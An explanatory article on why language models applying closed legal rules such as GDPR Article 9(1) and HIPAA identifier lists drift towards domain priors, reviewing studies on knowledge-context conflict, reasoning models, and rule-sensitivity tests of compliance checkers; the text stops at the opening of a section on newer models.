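# Training language models to follow the literal text of closed rules rather than domain priors

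## What a closed rule is and how a model can miss it

Companies and public bodies now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to check cases against written rules. For example, an employee pastes a clause of a law into the system, adds a customer record and asks whether the clause applies. The model's *verdict* is its decision on whether a case falls under a rule or complies with it. Using a model this way makes sense only if the verdict comes from the clause. But the model has been trained on a vast amount of writing about privacy, contracts and medicine, which inclines it towards an answer before it takes the clause into account. This leaning is the *domain prior*. When the clause and the prior agree, nobody notices which of them produced the verdict. Problems arise when they disagree, which is easiest to see with rules that consist of a list.

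A *closed rule* lists everything it covers, so anything not listed falls outside it. An *open rule* can cover cases it does not list, because it gives only examples ("such as"), ends in a catch-all ("and any other"), or relies on a broad standard such as "reasonable". A model shows *literal adherence* when it gives the verdict that follows from the supplied text, even where the domain prior favors a different one.

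Lawyers have long read lists as complete, a principle called *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that the expression of one thing implies the exclusion of others. The Congressional Research Service, in *Canons of Construction* (2025), gives the example of a statute that lists specific grounds for liability, from which a court may conclude that there are no others. Hotel guests reason the same way when they read that the price includes breakfast and parking and expect to pay for dinner. The Service adds that such principles are presumptions, which a statute's text and context can rebut. So before anyone can fault a model for going beyond a rule, someone has to establish that the rule is closed, which is easy with some texts.

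### A closed list and a partly open one

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 9(1), in the official text on EUR-Lex, prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, subject to ten exceptions in Article 9(2). The prohibition covers data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", data about health, and data about sex life or sexual orientation. The list ends there, with no "such as" or "other" to extend it to further types of data.

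The GDPR's drafters knew how to write an open list. In Article 4(14) they illustrate biometric data with "such as facial images", and in Article 6(4) they introduce the factors for reusing data with "inter alia", meaning "among other things". The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts sometimes infer from this kind of comparison that a legislature that knew how to write the broader provision chose not to. In recital 75, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the drafters list analysis of a person's "economic situation" among the practices that can put people at risk, but they left it out of Article 9. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also presents the categories as a complete list that does not include finances.

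A closed list can still contain broad items. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes how the EU's top court treated a website's mention of a colleague's injured foot as health data. The list is still closed because a case must match one of its items, however broadly a court reads them.

The US health-privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, contain a similar-looking list that works differently. Under the Safe Harbor method, patient records no longer count as identifiable if a hospital removes certain identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR, lists eighteen kinds of identifier. Seventeen are fairly specific, such as names, telephone numbers and medical record numbers,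 but the eighteenth is "Any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". Anyone who applied *expressio unius* to the seventeen specific items would therefore remove too little.

In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had language models strip identifiers from 100 cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital. The notes were full of local shorthand, such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings, which the researchers place under the catch-all. With a prompt that went through the eighteen categories, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 of these local identifiers. The catch-all already covered them, but the misses fell to 13 only when the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt.

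A few paragraphs later, the same regulation has a closed list. A hospital may share a "limited data set" for research under a data use agreement, but the data set must exclude sixteen kinds of identifier. Unlike the Safe Harbor list, this list has no catch-all and doesn't include dates, so a discharge date must come out under Safe Harbor but may stay in a limited data set. A model that had reduced HIPAA to "remove anything identifying" would do fairly well on the Safe Harbor list and badly on this one.

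### A record of salary and debts

Suppose a record lists a named person's salary of €3,400 a month and credit card debt of €12,000. Does the record fall under Article 9(1)?

The literal answer is no. Neither fact reveals anyone's origin, opinions, beliefs or union membership, and neither is genetic, biometric, medical or sexual. The record is still personal data, so the company that holds it needs a lawful basis under Article 6, but the special prohibition does not apply. (The record does have to be this bare. A payslip that shows a deduction for union dues reveals trade union membership, and then the answer is yes.)

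The prior-driven answer is yes, because financial data is sensitive. This is a reasonable view about privacy. Many people hold it, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which was written while the GDPR was still a proposal, and the European Consumer Organisation wanted the law to add financial data to its list of sensitive data. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), an analysis of corporate privacy policies, puts financial data in its own "high-risk" class, separate from the data that the GDPR treats as sensitive. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) compared four privacy laws and found that those of California and China give financial accounts special protection, but the GDPR does not.

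The ambiguity of "sensitive data" makes the problem worse. The Irish regulator describes the special categories as "certain types" of sensitive data, which implies that other sensitive data exist outside them. Many writers, however, use "sensitive data" as a synonym for the special categories. A model trained on both usages can combine "financial data is sensitive" with "sensitive data falls under Article 9" and wrongly conclude that financial data falls under Article 9, even though each statement is true in its own sense of "sensitive."

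A model can also reach the correct answer for the wrong reason. It might answer that Article 9(1) does not cover the record because an employer needs salary data to pay its staff. The verdict is right, but the reason belongs to Article 6, which deals with whether processing is necessary for a contract. Or the model might recall from some commentary that finances are not a special category, and not use the article in front of it. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verdict Without the Rule* that a correct verdict of this sort looks identical to one that required the rule. Legal educators have long assessed applying a rule to the facts and stating the legal outcome as separate skills, and Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) adopted this distinction in *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tests for language models.

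The difference becomes clear when the rule changes, for example if someone adds "data concerning a person's finances" to Article 9(1) and asks again about the same record.

| Where the answer comes from | Article 9(1) as written | Article 9(1) with finances added |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied list | Not covered (correct) | Covered (correct) |
| "Financial data is sensitive" | Covered (wrong) | Covered (correct) |
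| An irrelevant or remembered reason | Not covered (correct) | Not covered (wrong) |

A test with only one version of the rule would let one of the two faulty routes through.

### Where training comes in

A language model computes how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is after a given stretch of text. Developers build this ability through *pretraining*, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the word that came next more probable. The model picks up whatever regularities help with prediction, such as writers' habit of putting "financial" near "sensitive", but it isn't specifically taught privacy law at this stage.

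The *prompt* is the text the trained model receives when it is used. Here, it consists of Article 9(1), the record and the question. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the model processes the article with the same parameters that carry the domain prior. Both the article and the prior can therefore affect the answer, even when they conflict.

Developers can change the parameters further after pretraining. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model on inputs paired with correct outputs, such as several thousand records, each with a rule and the right verdict. In *preference optimisation*, they train it on pairs of answers, one marked better, so that it learns to favour the better kind. For the salary record, the better answer might be "not covered, because no listed item matches" and the worse one "covered, because financial data is sensitive".

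In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. If the score depends only on the verdict, the answer about paying staff gets the same score as the answer from the list.

### Adding, dropping and ignoring

A model that puts the salary record under Article 9(1) has added an item to the list. This is called *over-inclusion*, which means treating a case as covered by a rule although it matches no listed item. It happens with contracts as well as laws. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached Exhibit A, and the distributor must report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit, OpenAI's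 GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly if the prompt left out the definition and correctly if the prompt included it. Strong current models usually follow a definition given in the prompt, though Wu and Xiao found that supplying it fixed only about half of the errors in real contracts.

When an item is wrongly added to a closed list, a regulated company does work that the law does not require. A payroll firm that believes Article 9(1) applies to salaries must satisfy one of the ten exceptions, perhaps by collecting explicit consent from every employee, even though it could process the data on ordinary grounds. A regulator that relies on the same error spends staff time on breaches that did not happen and risks losing in court. It also, in effect, extends a prohibition, which only the legislature may do.

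A model can also remember the items on a list but miss a qualification attached to one of them. Article 9(1) covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. According to the recital on photographs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a photograph counts only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow identification or authentication. A model that remembers only "biometric data" would apply the prohibition to every ordinary photograph of a person.

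A model can also make the opposite error, because the exceptions have conditions too. Article 9(2)(e) lifts the prohibition for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". Without the last four words, a company could process a diagnosis that a newspaper had leaked. A model that omits a condition therefore burdens the company if the condition belongs to the prohibition, and exposes the patient if it belongs to an exception. Either mistake is harder for a regulator to catch than an item the model has added to the rule, because the verdict cites the right article and a category or exception that is in it.

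Sometimes the prompt itself contains these mistakes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of what ChatGPT stores about its users, used a model to sort personal information under the GDPR. The prompt introduces the Article 9(1) categories with the word "Examples", which makes a closed list look open, and shortens the biometric item to "biometric data". A model given this prompt shouldn't be blamed for classifying a salary under Article 9(1). It is worth checking that a prompt presents a closed list as closed before training a model to respect it.

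A model that ignores the rule altogether fails differently, because its verdict may well be correct. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from compliance questions, about 5% of verdicts changed across five open models, the largest of them Llama-3.3-70B. They attribute much of this to easy cases, in which the facts alone are enough to reach the answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of how lawyers and models read contracts, found that models were just as accurate on one very familiar type of agreement without seeing any of its language. Lawyers had a similar problem with one of the other contracts, where those who misread it mostly chose an arrangement that was very likely the industry default, though the parties had agreed on something else.

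Experience of a field is a good guide until someone writes an unusual rule or changes a familiar one. Pointing to the wording won't help a person challenge a decision that wasn't based on it. Regulators face this problem when a rule is amended. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, EU member states have agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, including a new exception that would allow the processing of sensitive data for biometric verification and for developing and operating AI systems. If that becomes law, companies will paste the new article into their prompts and expect new verdicts. A model that ignores the supplied text will keep applying the old article, and a good score on last year's cases will not reveal this.

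## Why learned knowledge outweighs the supplied text

A language model combines the article in the prompt and its domain prior in the same calculation, with no separate step for choosing between them. When the answer must be "covered" or "not covered", it depends on how strongly each source supports either option. So a model can process every word of Article 9(1) and still wrongly classify a salary record as covered.

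### The verdict as a sum of two pulls

A simple formula captures the idea:

verdict score = pull of the prior + pull of the rule text

A positive score favours "covered" and a negative score favours "not covered". The score is measured in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "covered" to the probability of "not covered". A score of 0 means a 50% probability of "covered", +2 means about 88% and −2 about 12%. Log-odds suit language models because a model gives every candidate word a raw score before computing probabilities, and the difference between two words' raw scores is the log-odds between them.

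The numbers in this salary record example are invented. Without the article, the model leans towards "covered" at +2.0 because financial data is sensitive.

| Case | Pull of the prior | Pull of the rule text | Score | Probability of "covered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, Article 9(1) as written | +2.0 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 62% (wrong) |
| Salary, finances added to the list | +2.0 | +1.5 | +3.5 | 97% (correct) |
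| Shoe size, Article 9(1) as written | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 18% (correct) |
| Salary, article as written, plus an instruction to use only the listed items | +2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 12% (correct) |

In the first row, the article lowers the probability of "covered" from 88% to 62%. If the model gives the more likely answer, the verdict is still "covered", both before and after someone adds finances to the list. An unchanged verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the rule, because the rule's influence may have been in the right direction but too weak to change the verdict. The same influence is strong enough to decide the verdict for shoe sizes, because the model has no prior about them to overcome.

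The formula also shows that the error can be fixed by weakening the prior or giving the rule text more weight. It doesn't cover cases where the model misreads the list, and the rule text itself makes the wrong answer more likely.

### Conflicts over facts

Most of the evidence on how learned knowledge competes with supplied text comes from factual questions. Researchers show a model a document that contradicts what it learned in training and record which answer the model gives. Early results seemed to clash. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, but adopted its answer about 96% of the time in a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues.

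Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still described the original person or place. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the new answer throughout. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing the two papers, and Jeripity Venkata's own experiments did not vary how coherent the documents were.

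Those experiments varied the situation instead. They used 450 questions, many about films and other creative works, each paired with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. When the document came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

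In that second situation, how well known the fact was mattered, which Jeripity Venkata estimated from Wikipedia page views. GPT-5.5 followed the document on 94.6% of the obscure questions and 71.0% of the well-known ones. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly varied. In a logistic regression, multiplying a subject's page views by about 2.7 went with 31% to 40% lower odds of following the document, depending on the model. Claude's fall from 95.3% to 71.7% is about 2 points of log-odds, as much as the invented prior in the salary example.

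Further training can make a strong prior harder to override. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger one. After training, the model was more likely to keep its old answer when the supplied document changed. The increase was about 5 percentage points where its earlier preference was weakest and about 20 where it was strongest.

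The instruction had the largest effect. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions with the same documents and changed only the instruction. All five followed the document essentially every time when told to use only that, but when told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

A company should write "apply only this article" in the prompt, but the instruction is less reliable when the answer takes more work to extract from the text. The company should also avoid asking for the model's first impression before showing the article, because that recreates the situation in which the prior did best.

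### When the answer takes more than copying

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, held the conflict between learned knowledge and the supplied text fixed and varied the task. They asked a model each question in several wordings and kept only the questions for which it consistently gave one answer and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. In one example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid impact. The plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and the implausible one to a dance party.

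All six models did worse when a passage contradicted what they had learned and they had to answer from the passage alone, with some paraphrase or inference. The contradiction made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2, the newest model, which scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. The pattern held under stronger instructions, although the scores changed.

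Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict Jeripity Venkata's experiment, in which the models almost always followed the document. In that experiment, the document was a single sentence that stated the answer, so following it was close to copying. Sun and colleagues also screened out questions on which the model had no settled answer. In Jeripity Venkata's main set, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without a document and Claude 52%, so on some questions the models may have had little prior knowledge for the document to override.

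Applying a closed rule is even less like copying. Article 9(1) contains no sentence saying that salaries are not special-category data, so the model has to compare the salary with every item on the list and conclude that none matches. Its training data, however, probably contained many versions of the sentence "Financial data is sensitive". The rule text therefore starts at a disadvantage that the factual experiments mostly don't reproduce.

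GPT-5.2 found plausible contradictions much harder to ignore than implausible ones. When Sun and colleagues told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. But when the models were supposed to use the passage, they showed no strong preference for plausible ones. A model tested on invented rules therefore may not follow a sensible-looking amendment more often than an odd one.

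The study also found that simply repeating the passage in the prompt improved answers on the passage-only task about as much as adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the usual view, and sometimes more. In the formula, repetition increases the text's influence. A side effect was that the remaining wrong answers tended to be whichever answer appeared most often.

The same conflict can distort grading. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache but also says that most tooth pain can be treated at home. Asked whether home treatment is possible, a model correctly answered yes based on the passage, but it also repeated the bad advice. GPT-4o, acting as grader, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader with the same prior about financial data could mark the correct verdict on the salary record as an error.

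### Where stored knowledge enters the network

The influences of the supplied text and of learned knowledge correspond roughly to different parts of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The *attention* part brings in information from other positions in the prompt, which is how the words of the article reach the position where the model writes its answer. The *feed-forward* part then processes each position separately, and earlier research identified it as the main store of knowledge from training.

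Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, build on that research, which describes the feed-forward part as a kind of memory. Its output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each v is a list of numbers fixed in training, and each a measures how closely the current input matches a learned pattern. For example, a mention of credit card debt might match patterns connected with privacy and so add a term that favours "sensitive", whatever the article lists.

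Huang and colleagues counted how many of these a values were above zero while LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered questions. In a group of layers from the middle of the network onwards, more were above zero when the answer contradicted the supplied passage than when it agreed. That is only a correlation, so they also scaled down the activity of those layers. The contradicting answers became less probable, which is evidence that the layers help to produce them.

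They then completely switched off the feed-forward parts of eight layers. The results below are averages over six sets of questions on which the model's stored answer conflicted with an accurate passage. The training in the table teaches the model to prefer answers that depend on the passage.

| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | Passage's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Eight feed-forward parts off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
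| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Switching off the layers achieved most of the improvement without any training, which supports the account of where the prior enters. Combining the two added little beyond a small further drop in stored answers. However, the location is only approximate. When Huang and colleagues switched off randomly chosen feed-forward layers instead, the model still gave the passage's answer 67.7% of the time. When they switched off ten or more of the selected layers, the model's use of the passage fell sharply, so these layers must do something besides supply unwanted answers.

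A model's learned knowledge may help it understand the supplied passage. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested small open models and separated two kinds of error. In the first, the model sticks to its stored answer. In the second, it abandons that answer but takes the wrong one from the passage. On a set of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension collection, the first kind made up 16.4% of answers and the second 7.1%. Prompts that told the model to rely on the passage cut the first to 9% but raised the second to 14.1%. Methods that adjust word probabilities directly, such as the contrastive decoding covered in a later section, also cut the first to 9% but raised the second to 16.4%, leaving slightly more errors in total than with no intervention.

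Applying Article 9(1) of the GDPR requires background knowledge. For example, a model has to know that a prescription for insulin reveals something about health. If a method weakens everything the model knows about personal data, the model may correctly stop treating a salary as special category data but also wrongly stop treating the prescription as such.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models can write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This should help with closed rules, since the model could check the conditions one by one. But a model can also use these steps to justify ignoring an unusual condition.

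For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and logic puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In one puzzle, the rabbits from Fibonacci's problem, whose numbers normally grow every month, were "permanently infertile". Without extended reasoning, a model correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same, but with reasoning it treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typing error.

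The researchers tested several models with reasoning on and off. On the altered puzzles, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 68% to 37% and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73% to 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. Qwen3-32B's errors with reasoning on came mostly after it had taken the altered conditions into account. An automated judge found that its early reasoning reflected those conditions in 96% of attempts, compared with 84% when reasoning was off.

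Jang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The model reinterprets a plain condition until it fits the familiar problem, assumes that the user made a mistake, or attends to only part of the instructions. With a legal text, a model could similarly read "data concerning health" to include financial health, assume that the drafters left out finances by oversight, or overlook the biometric item's condition about identifying people.

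Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) raised its score from 30% to 51% on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered it from 73% to 29% on the originals. Reminders in the prompt helped less, raising the score on altered problems to 43% at best. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a similar study of 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, found that prompts for structured thinking improved results across the models it tested but did not close the gap.

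These models are old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. The study shows that the prior remains strong in recent models, but all nine ran without extended reasoning, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects the prior.

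More recent models show the same weakness when a problem has a familiar subject. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported solution to a bare logical problem in 46 of 48 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 43. When researchers presented the constraints as biology, Claude found it in only 13 of 48 and chose a slightly less well-supported solution that biology favoured in 34. It chose that solution once in the comparison without the scientific framing. The effect was smaller for the GPT models. This resembles the salary problem because the model can do the logic, but the subject matter leads it to another answer.

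Reasoning sometimes helps. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score on questions that tempt a model into a default assumption, at 87% compared with an average of 52%. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning had the worst score, 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 73%. Each score seems to be based on only about fifteen answers, so the ranking could easily change. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) looked at words such as "some", which strictly allows "all" although most people take it to mean "not all". GPT-5 read such words more literally the longer it reasoned. With longer reasoning, Claude models became either more or less literal, depending on the answer format.

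None of these tests used a statute, but they give good reason to measure a model with reasoning both on and off. They don't support assuming that the longer answer will follow the text more closely.

Reading a model's reasoning won't settle whether the supplied text or learned knowledge decided its verdict, either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) collected cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different prompts. The written reasoning for opposite answers scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for unrelated questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same three facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki both in a response that partly accepted a false claim that he was a politician and in one that rejected it. A model could likewise recite every category in Article 9(1) and then answer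 "covered".

### From facts to rules

Some of this should carry over to legal rules. Familiar views will probably be harder to override than obscure ones, so errors should cluster around topics that are common in the training data, such as finances. Telling the model which source governs should also help. Conflict between learned knowledge and the supplied text should cause more errors when the model has to reason from the text than when it can copy the answer.

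A rule differs from a document about a film mainly in that it is a norm rather than a factual claim. If the document names the wrong director, the model's stored knowledge is evidence against it, and a model that resists the document may be right. Facts about the world can't refute Article 9(1) in this way. Even if financial data is sensitive, leaks of it ruin people and the drafters should have listed it, the list doesn't contain it. Some of the factual studies treat resistance to a document as a useful defence against misinformation, but their results can't be used to decide how much a model should resist a rule. When the question is what the supplied text covers, the model shouldn't resist it at all.

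A model can properly use its stored knowledge to question whether the supplied text is the law. If someone pastes in a version of Article 9(1) that includes finances, the model may recognise that this differs from the official text, and the user would want to know. But which rule is in force is a separate factual question, so the model can add a warning and still give the verdict that the pasted version dictates.

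A model also needs knowledge to match a case to the items on the list, as with the union dues on a payslip, which the article doesn't mention. In the formula, this knowledge belongs in the pull of the rule text because it helps establish whether a listed item matches. The belief that financial data is sensitive doesn't belong there, because it pushes the model towards "covered" without matching the case to any item. Training for literal adherence has to remove the influence of such beliefs and keep that of the matching knowledge, although both come from the same parameters and perhaps from the same layers.

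## Testing whether a verdict depends on the rule

Descriptions of violations tend to sound negative, and a compliance checker can score well just by detecting that tone. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined OmniCompliance-100K, a collection of regulatory enforcement cases, each with a rule and an account of what someone did. The researchers removed the sentence stating each case's outcome, then applied a sentiment detector built from film reviews. It averaged 0.914 across 20 regulatory domains. This score is the probability that a detector ranks a random violation above a random compliant case, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.896 with the rule in the text and 0.931 without it.

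Other collections have the same weakness. In four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues checked, word counting worked so well that the benchmark couldn't show whether a more sophisticated detector used the rule. Human experts labeled one of the four, AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents was still enough to predict the labels.

A language model that gets 91% of such cases right may have applied the rule or recognised the kind of case that usually ends in a fine. To tell the difference, researchers keep the case fixed and change the rule. A model's *rule sensitivity* is how often its verdict changes when the rule is changed.

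### Deleting, swapping and negating

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues altered each rule in three ways. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from a different domain, or negated it by turning "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". (They skipped the negation for rules that contain neither word.) Their measure is called Output Compliance Sensitivity, or OCS. For each alteration of a rule:

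OCS = 1 if V(case, rule) ≠ V(case, altered rule), and 0 otherwise

V is the model's verdict. A case's score is the average over the alterations that apply to it, and the model's score is the average of its case scores.

Here are five invented cases, with an invented model that gets all five right under the original rules.

| Case | Original rule | Original verdict | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | OCS |
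|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop keeps customer records for 400 days | Shops must delete records within 90 days | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | 0/3 |
| A shop deletes customer records after 30 days | Shops must delete records within 90 days | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant | Violation | 1/3 |
| A clinic sends a diagnosis to the wrong patient | Clinics must keep diagnoses confidential | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | 0/3 |
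| A bank accepts a €2,500 cash deposit | Banks must refuse cash deposits above €2,000 | Violation | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant | 3/3 |
| A school publishes exam results by name | Schools may publish results only by candidate number | Violation | Violation | Compliant | n/a | 1/2 |

The model's accuracy is 100%, but its OCS is (0 + 0.33 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 5, or about 0.37. Only the bank case depends on the rule throughout, because nothing about a €2,500 deposit looks wrong without a €2,000 limit.

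A perfect model would have an OCS of 0.87 on these cases, assuming that a missing or irrelevant rule forbids nothing. Every case is then compliant after a deletion or a swap, so the verdicts on the four violations should change, but the shop that deletes its records early was already compliant. Negation should change all four verdicts it applies to. A perfect model would score lower on a set with fewer violations. OCS also counts verdict changes in the wrong direction, so it is better for detecting a problem than for measuring how well a model follows rules.

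### Five open models

Sadhu and colleagues ran the test on five open models, with up to 200 cases from each of 20 domains. The domains ranged from the GDPR and HIPAA to the platform policies of Reddit and GitHub. The models had to answer in one word.

| Model | OCS, deleted | OCS, swapped | OCS, negated | OCS overall | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
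| Mistral-7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Two of the general-purpose models were slightly more accurate without the rule. About half of the cases were violations, so a model that assumed nothing was forbidden when the rule was missing would have scored around 0.5 on deletion, but none scored above 0.08.

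The deletion scores are partly excusable, because a model that receives no rule may reasonably assume that the user means the usual one. That excuse doesn't apply to negation, where the prompt contains a rule that requires the opposite, yet even Qwen kept more than 86% of its verdicts. Some of the negated rules must have looked like typing errors, though, and the altered puzzles in the previous section showed that models tend to change odd conditions back to familiar ones.

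Llama Guard's score shows only that it couldn't do the task in this form. It is a safety classifier with 14 fixed categories of harmful content, and the researchers put each regulation where those categories normally go. It answered "compliant" almost every time, and a model that always gives the same answer has an OCS of zero whatever the reason. The result is therefore poor evidence about classifiers designed to accept new policies.

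### The cases where deletion matters

The researchers then picked out the cases that each model got right with the rule but wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, or 2% to 5% of the sample. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts and all 49 of Llama Guard's. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models respond strongly to the rule when the answer depends on it.

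The high rate of changed verdicts after swapping rules probably overstates how much the models depend on the rule. The researchers chose cases where deleting the rule changed the verdict. Swapping in an irrelevant rule, such as one about crypto-assets for a hospital case, should usually change the verdict too, because it helps no more than having no rule. The high rate therefore follows largely from the choice of cases. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose rate was clearly higher than pairing its verdicts at random would produce. Negating the rule is a more informative test because the rule stays on topic and only its meaning changes. Negation changed just 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts in the same subset, although each figure is based on only 31 to 53 cases.

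This suggests that the models detect whether a relevant rule is present more reliably than they follow what it requires. For closed lists, following the exact text matters more, because a few words can decide the verdict. Article 9(1) is relevant to a salary record with or without finances on its list, but adding them changes the verdict.

Rule sensitivity also depends on the material. Llama-3.3-70B's OCS was 0.081 on OmniCompliance, 0.255 on two LegalBench tasks, and 0.318 on ContractNLI, where the model decides whether a contract excerpt supports or contradicts a statement. The LegalBench score is hard to interpret because accuracy there was 49.7%, no better than guessing, and a model that is guessing may change its answer for any reason. Accuracy on ContractNLI was 78.6%. OCS is probably higher there because a contract excerpt doesn't sound like a violation or a non-violation, so the model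 has to compare the excerpt with the statement. A company that wants to know how sensitive its own system is will have to test it on its own cases.

### Quoting the clause and steering the model

Sadhu and colleagues found that making models quote the relevant clause before answering didn't significantly improve any model's accuracy. This held both for cases where no alteration had changed Llama-3.3-70B's verdict and for cases where at least two had. The only statistically significant effect was in the first group, where Qwen2.5-7B became 2.8 percentage points less accurate.

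They also tried *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. They subtracted the average activity for violations from the average for compliant cases, then added multiples of the difference to one layer in each of two Llama models. Pushing towards "compliant" didn't significantly help, and pushing the other way tended to hurt. Altering the rule had moved the models' activity along this direction by only 13% to 23% of its usual size, so the direction may carry little information about the rule.

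The researchers scored both experiments by accuracy, so neither settles whether the remedies make models use the rule. The two Llama models were already about 92% accurate on the insensitive cases before steering, which left little room for improvement. A model could begin to rely on the clause and still give the same verdicts on these cases. Repeating the deletion and negation tests under the new prompt would have answered the question more directly.

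The standard prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, a problem the researchers acknowledge. This cut removes sex life, sexual orientation and the words "shall be prohibited" from Article 9(1) of the GDPR. If the only "must" in a rule came after the cut, the negated prompt may have been identical to the original. The quote-the-clause prompt used the full text, so it changed both the instruction and the amount of rule text. Some of the low OCS scores therefore reflect truncated rules, but the study can't show how many.

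### Newer models

The five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In tests, newer models respond much more to a change of policy, at least when the change is obvious.

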